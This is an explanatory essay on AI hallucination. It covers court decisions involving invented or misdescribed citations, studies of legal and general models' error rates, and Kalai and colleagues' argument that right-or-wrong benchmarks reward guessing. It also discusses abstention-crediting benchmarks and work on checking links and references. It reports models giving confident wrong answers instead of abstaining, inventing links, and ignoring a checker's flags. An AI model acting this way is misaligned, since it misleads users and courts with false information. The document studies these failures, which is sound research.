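Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court or tribunal discusses the use of AI beyond a passing reference and finds or implies that somebody relied on invented material. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He excludes false citations with no link to AI. Most entries concern invented cases, but he also records false quotations and misdescribed decisions. His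 entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

Some courts only gave a warning, so an entry doesn't always mean a punishment. Of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers, including 116 with a professional sanction. Where the lawyers' entries recorded a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, although these sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

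The database can't show what share of filings contain invented cases. An invented case enters it only if an opponent or judge notices the problem, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Nobody knows how many false citations are missed at one of these steps, or how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. American cases are easier to find because US court records are more accessible. A rising count can therefore mean more inventions, more checking or a more thorough search.

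The same caution applies to the recent fall in cases. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible because new assistants invent references much less often, but the latest figure covers less than two months and may grow as he finds more decisions. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases "all things considered".

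Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. Sobel, Liu and Park found no spike in invalid case citations after generative AI came into use. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before generative AI, when humans made all the mistakes.

Lawyers may still have filed citations that AI invented. If AI had added one false citation to every 200, the defective share would have risen from 6% to about 6.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in typing errors. Sobel, Liu and Park also argue that the form of an AI-invented citation doesn't distinguish it from a human error. If they are right, even a program that finds every defective citation can't identify, from the citations alone, which ones a model invented.

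### Error rates of models and legal tools

Asking models questions with known answers makes it easier to measure their error rates. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study, asked publicly available models about randomly chosen federal court cases. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a case existed, to harder ones about what the court had decided. The models' answers conflicted with the legal facts at least 58% of the time. The models also predicted their own errors poorly and often accepted false assumptions in a question, as ChatGPT did when Schwartz asked for cases that supported his argument.

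Those models worked from memory. Legal database companies then released research tools that first search for relevant documents and give them to a model, a method called retrieval. Some advertised these tools as free, or nearly free, of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested one tool from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. Each gave hallucinated answers between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

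These percentages cover more than invented cases, since Magesh and colleagues also counted answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that didn't support the claim. A tool with a database of real decisions can easily supply a genuine citation, but the model still writes the sentence that describes it. Both studies tested systems that are now old. All were products for the public or for lawyers, so neither study gives a rate for base models.

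### Real cases with false quotations

A brief can contain invented law even if every case in it exists. Six of the cases cited in "Varghese" have correct names and citations, but the real decisions either don't contain the words quoted from them or don't support the point they're cited for. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, is about punishing lawyers for misconduct and doesn't discuss the pause on lawsuits during bankruptcy.

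A more recent example comes from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Will (2026) describes a brief in which the opposing side found false quotations, invented legal propositions and some fictitious citations. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted using an AI tool without checking its output. He filed a corrected version the next day and later insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

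The judge, Lori Will, found that the correction had removed quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. For example, Rollo still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real decision from 2002, for the idea that the people who run a company nearly always have the same financial interests as the company. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

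A program that looks up case names would find *Perconti* and report no problem. It could also search the decision for a quoted sentence and show that the words aren't there. That search no longer worked once Rollo had deleted the quotation marks, because a lawyer may summarize a decision in any words. Somebody then had to read *Perconti* and judge whether the summary was fair.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise, which combines a language model with search. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations before he filed the brief. In November 2026 the court fined Rollo $2,500 but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

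The lawyer's response to the discovery made matters worse, as it had in *Mata*, where Judge Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if Schwartz and LoDuca had admitted the problem in March or April. In August 2026 another federal judge, Choe-Groves, imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had disclosed his own AI errors to the court in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*.

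Newer AI systems can help check citations, but they find invented cases more reliably than false accounts of real ones. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web before judging each citation. GPT-5 caught all of the nonexistent cases, but only 82.6% of the false quotations and 84.0% of the passages that misrepresented a decision.

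## What training after pretraining and outside checks add

A base model's text has no reliable sign of what the model invented, so developers and users have to add one. Post-training can teach a model to write "I don't know" where a base model would have filled in a birthplace. A program can also compare the model's text with a library catalog or a web page.

Cheang and colleagues found that training a base model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong works unevenly. Telling a model to answer only if it knows can also fail. When Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

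### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because benchmarks reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns zero. Even with a 1% chance, guessing has the higher average score, as in an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

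Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. If the test counts only correct answers, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that gave 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and an admission of ignorance may score lower than a passable reply that contains invented content. Several of the benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, which sometimes accepts a confident wrong answer. These findings show that the benchmarks reward guessing, but the 2025 paper includes no experiment measuring how much of the guessing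 in real models comes from this incentive.

### A stated penalty for wrong answers

Their proposal is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

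points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, lose 1 | t = 0.75, lose 3 | t = 0.9, lose 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
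| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed on 40 questions would drop from 70 points to −20, and the one that abstained would stay at 60.

Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties like this, and so has earlier research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want researchers to state the confidence threshold for answering openly and to add the penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. When the threshold is hidden, a mild penalty favors models that guess more and a severe one favors cautious models, so developers have no agreed target. When it is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. The penalties belong in existing benchmarks because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

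A model can follow such instructions well without printing a percentage. Researchers can compare its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds to see whether it becomes more careful as the penalty rises.

But a threshold only limits the number of wrong answers, and those that remain look like the rest of the model's answers. The model also needs a usable estimate of its own confidence, and post-training often damages calibration. Long documents are harder still. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error whether it contains one false detail or twenty, though they acknowledge that a scale would be more natural.

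Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would quickly leave a chatbot that declined a large share of their questions, and that estimating uncertainty would make each answer more expensive to compute. These commercial objections give companies a reason to prefer a model that guesses even if the benchmarks change, but they do not affect the arithmetic of the proposal.

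### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall that gives credit for abstaining. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. It has 3,000 open questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of the published results is what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

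$$\frac{\text{incorrect answers}}{\text{incorrect answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
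| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The table shows that post-training can produce very different habits in models of similar ability. The rate also depends on the effort setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is only 4% at medium effort. Because all five models are post-trained assistants, the table doesn't measure how often base models invent content.

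The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose a model answers 75 questions out of 100 correctly and has a rate of 59%. It gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 25, or about 15, so roughly one in six of its 90 or so answers is false.

Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Even this model, then, gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on more than half of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right.

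A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%.

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to $t=0.5$ in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. A harsher penalty would change the ranking. For example, an imaginary model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4% would get only 1.6% of all questions wrong. With a penalty of 1, Fable scores 67 and the imaginary model about 58. With a penalty of 3, Fable scores 43 and the imaginary model about 55. Kalai and colleagues want thresholds stated in advance because Fable might have declined more questions if its instructions had included the penalty.

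### Whether the incentives have changed

There are some signs that mainstream evaluations now give credit for abstaining. According to Kalai and colleagues, the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index found that hallucination benchmarks had been slow to gain adoption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists AA-Omniscience in its section on factuality.

The test also counts toward Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. If a model knows 75 answers out of 100 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly, guessing on all 25 would raise its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points and add 0.75 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from zero to 100%, which would subtract 5 points, so the model would score higher on this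 part of the index by declining to answer those questions.

The effect has already shown up in the rankings. When Gemini 4 Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra on the index in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Other parts of the index still encourage guessing. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions that makes up 10% of the index, uses a language model to check whether each answer matches the correct one, so a blank can't be marked correct.

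Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Fable now gives between six and seven correct answers for every wrong one. The scores are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, but that change made the test harder.

### Building a marker into pretraining

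Researchers have also tried to change pretraining so that the base model itself learns to write a marker. The simplest design labels each document with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for most of training, then left the addresses out for the last part so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ordinary pretraining with a third less data. Adding an address to the prompt also changed the output, and even a made-up one, factquizmaster.com, improved performance on general-knowledge questions.

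Such a label indicates what kind of document the model should continue. It applies to the whole document, so it can't distinguish a birthplace learned in training from an invented one in the same paragraph. A biography generated under a Wikipedia address may contain fewer errors, but any that remain appear under a reputable label.

A more ambitious design ties each fact to the document it came from. In *CitePretrain* (2025), Huang, Chen and colleagues continued pretraining two Qwen2.5 models on documents with identifiers, then trained them to cite those identifiers in their answers. Adding synthetic text that restated each fact in several ways worked better than just appending an identifier to each document. The synthetic text trained the models both to recall facts from a given source and to name the source of a given fact. Citation precision improved by up to 30.2%. Khalifa, Wadden and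 colleagues had tried the basic idea with invented biographies in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024).

The identifier gives a reader something to check, which ordinary base model text lacks. But the model generates the identifier token by token, like the rest of its text, so it can attach a real identifier to a claim that the identified document doesn't contain.

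The third design adds a special token for "I don't know" to the vocabulary. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, changed the training target at each position where the model's top prediction was wrong. Instead of giving all of the target probability to the real next token, they moved a share $\lambda$ to the new token:

$$\lambda=\Pi\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

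Here $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{top}}$ are the model's probabilities for the real token and for its top prediction, and $\Pi$ is the largest share the new token can receive. In the Yorkshire painter example, the model's top prediction was Leeds, with a probability of 0.40. If $\Pi$ is one half, the new token's share is 12.5% when the document continues with York (probability 0.30), 37.5% when it continues with Whitby (probability 0.10), and zero when it continues with Leeds.

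After further pretraining with this target, the models expressed uncertainty in places where they would previously have made mistakes, and lost only a little of their knowledge. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to putting a marker in the text itself. But the training signal comes from failed predictions of any kind, including those where the text uses a different word for the same thing, so the token can reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. And where the corpus repeats a misconception, the prediction succeeds, so training doesn't teach the model to use the token.

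### Searching the web and checking links

Search tools can supply facts a model never stored. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Models with search also invent some of the links they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links given by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, and as out of date if there was a copy. The archive is incomplete, so this method can count a link as invented when the page once existed but was never archived.

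By this measure, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write a long report, had the highest rate and gave 113 links per query. OpenAI's equivalent agent invented only 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once worked. For four other OpenAI systems, every dead link appeared to be invented, which suggests that these systems did not simply copy addresses from their search results.

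The researchers then gave three models a small program that tests links, and let them replace the bad ones before finishing an answer.

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true figure for GPT-5.1 is probably somewhat higher, because invented links alone account for 1.8% in a separate breakdown of its final answers. The program couldn't classify 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to pages that were live or blocked only to automated visitors.

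Checking helps only if the model acts on the result. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still dead.

### Correcting references from a database

A reference with a working link can still list the wrong authors or page numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a standard format with a separate field for each detail. All three models could search the web and did so for 97.4% of the references. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

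Most of the errors were omissions. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% came from a different paper. The scoring for the author field compared only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname to match lowered accuracy on the author field from 90.7% to 79.6%.

Search did not make up for missing knowledge. Field accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Accuracy on page numbers fell the most, from 93.2% for famous papers to 41.4% for recent ones. The models searched for nearly all of the recent papers too, so the difficulty was in using what they found. The companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a detail from a page or filled it in from memory.

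Rao and Callison-Burch then tested a tool that fetches a paper's record from publishers' databases without using a language model. In the more successful version, a model first wrote a reference, a program looked up the record and compared the titles, and the model revised its draft field by field. Accuracy rose to 91.5% for fields and 78.3% for whole references, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. That figure was 4.8% when the models had to search and call the tool in a single step.

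These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. In the more successful version, the program received each paper's correct web address or identifier from the test set, which a user who doubts a reference may not have. The researchers had also used the same tool to collect much of the answer key, so corrected references matched it partly because both came from the same records. A lookup also helps little when a draft describes the wrong paper. It fully corrected 57.9% of references with one or two wrong fields, but only 2 of the 14 in which most details came from another work.

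Databases and archives offer a way to tell true references from invented ones outside the model, by checking whether a matching record exists. A checker needs only the finished text to look for that record, so the method works equally well on documents from a base model. However, it works only for claims that somebody has recorded in a searchable place. In the single-step version, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, although every paper in the test was real. For the birthplace of a little-known painter, there may be no record.

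### Real sources that don't support the claim

A reference can pass all of these checks and still not support the claim it is attached to, as when lawyers' briefs cited real decisions but misdescribed them. Rao and colleagues leave one such problem, quotations that don't appear on the cited page, to a separate study.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of failure for medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They broke each answer into statements and used a language model to compare each statement with its cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current rates may be lower. The method also has some of the original problem, because the language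 model that judges whether a source supports a statement can make mistakes too.
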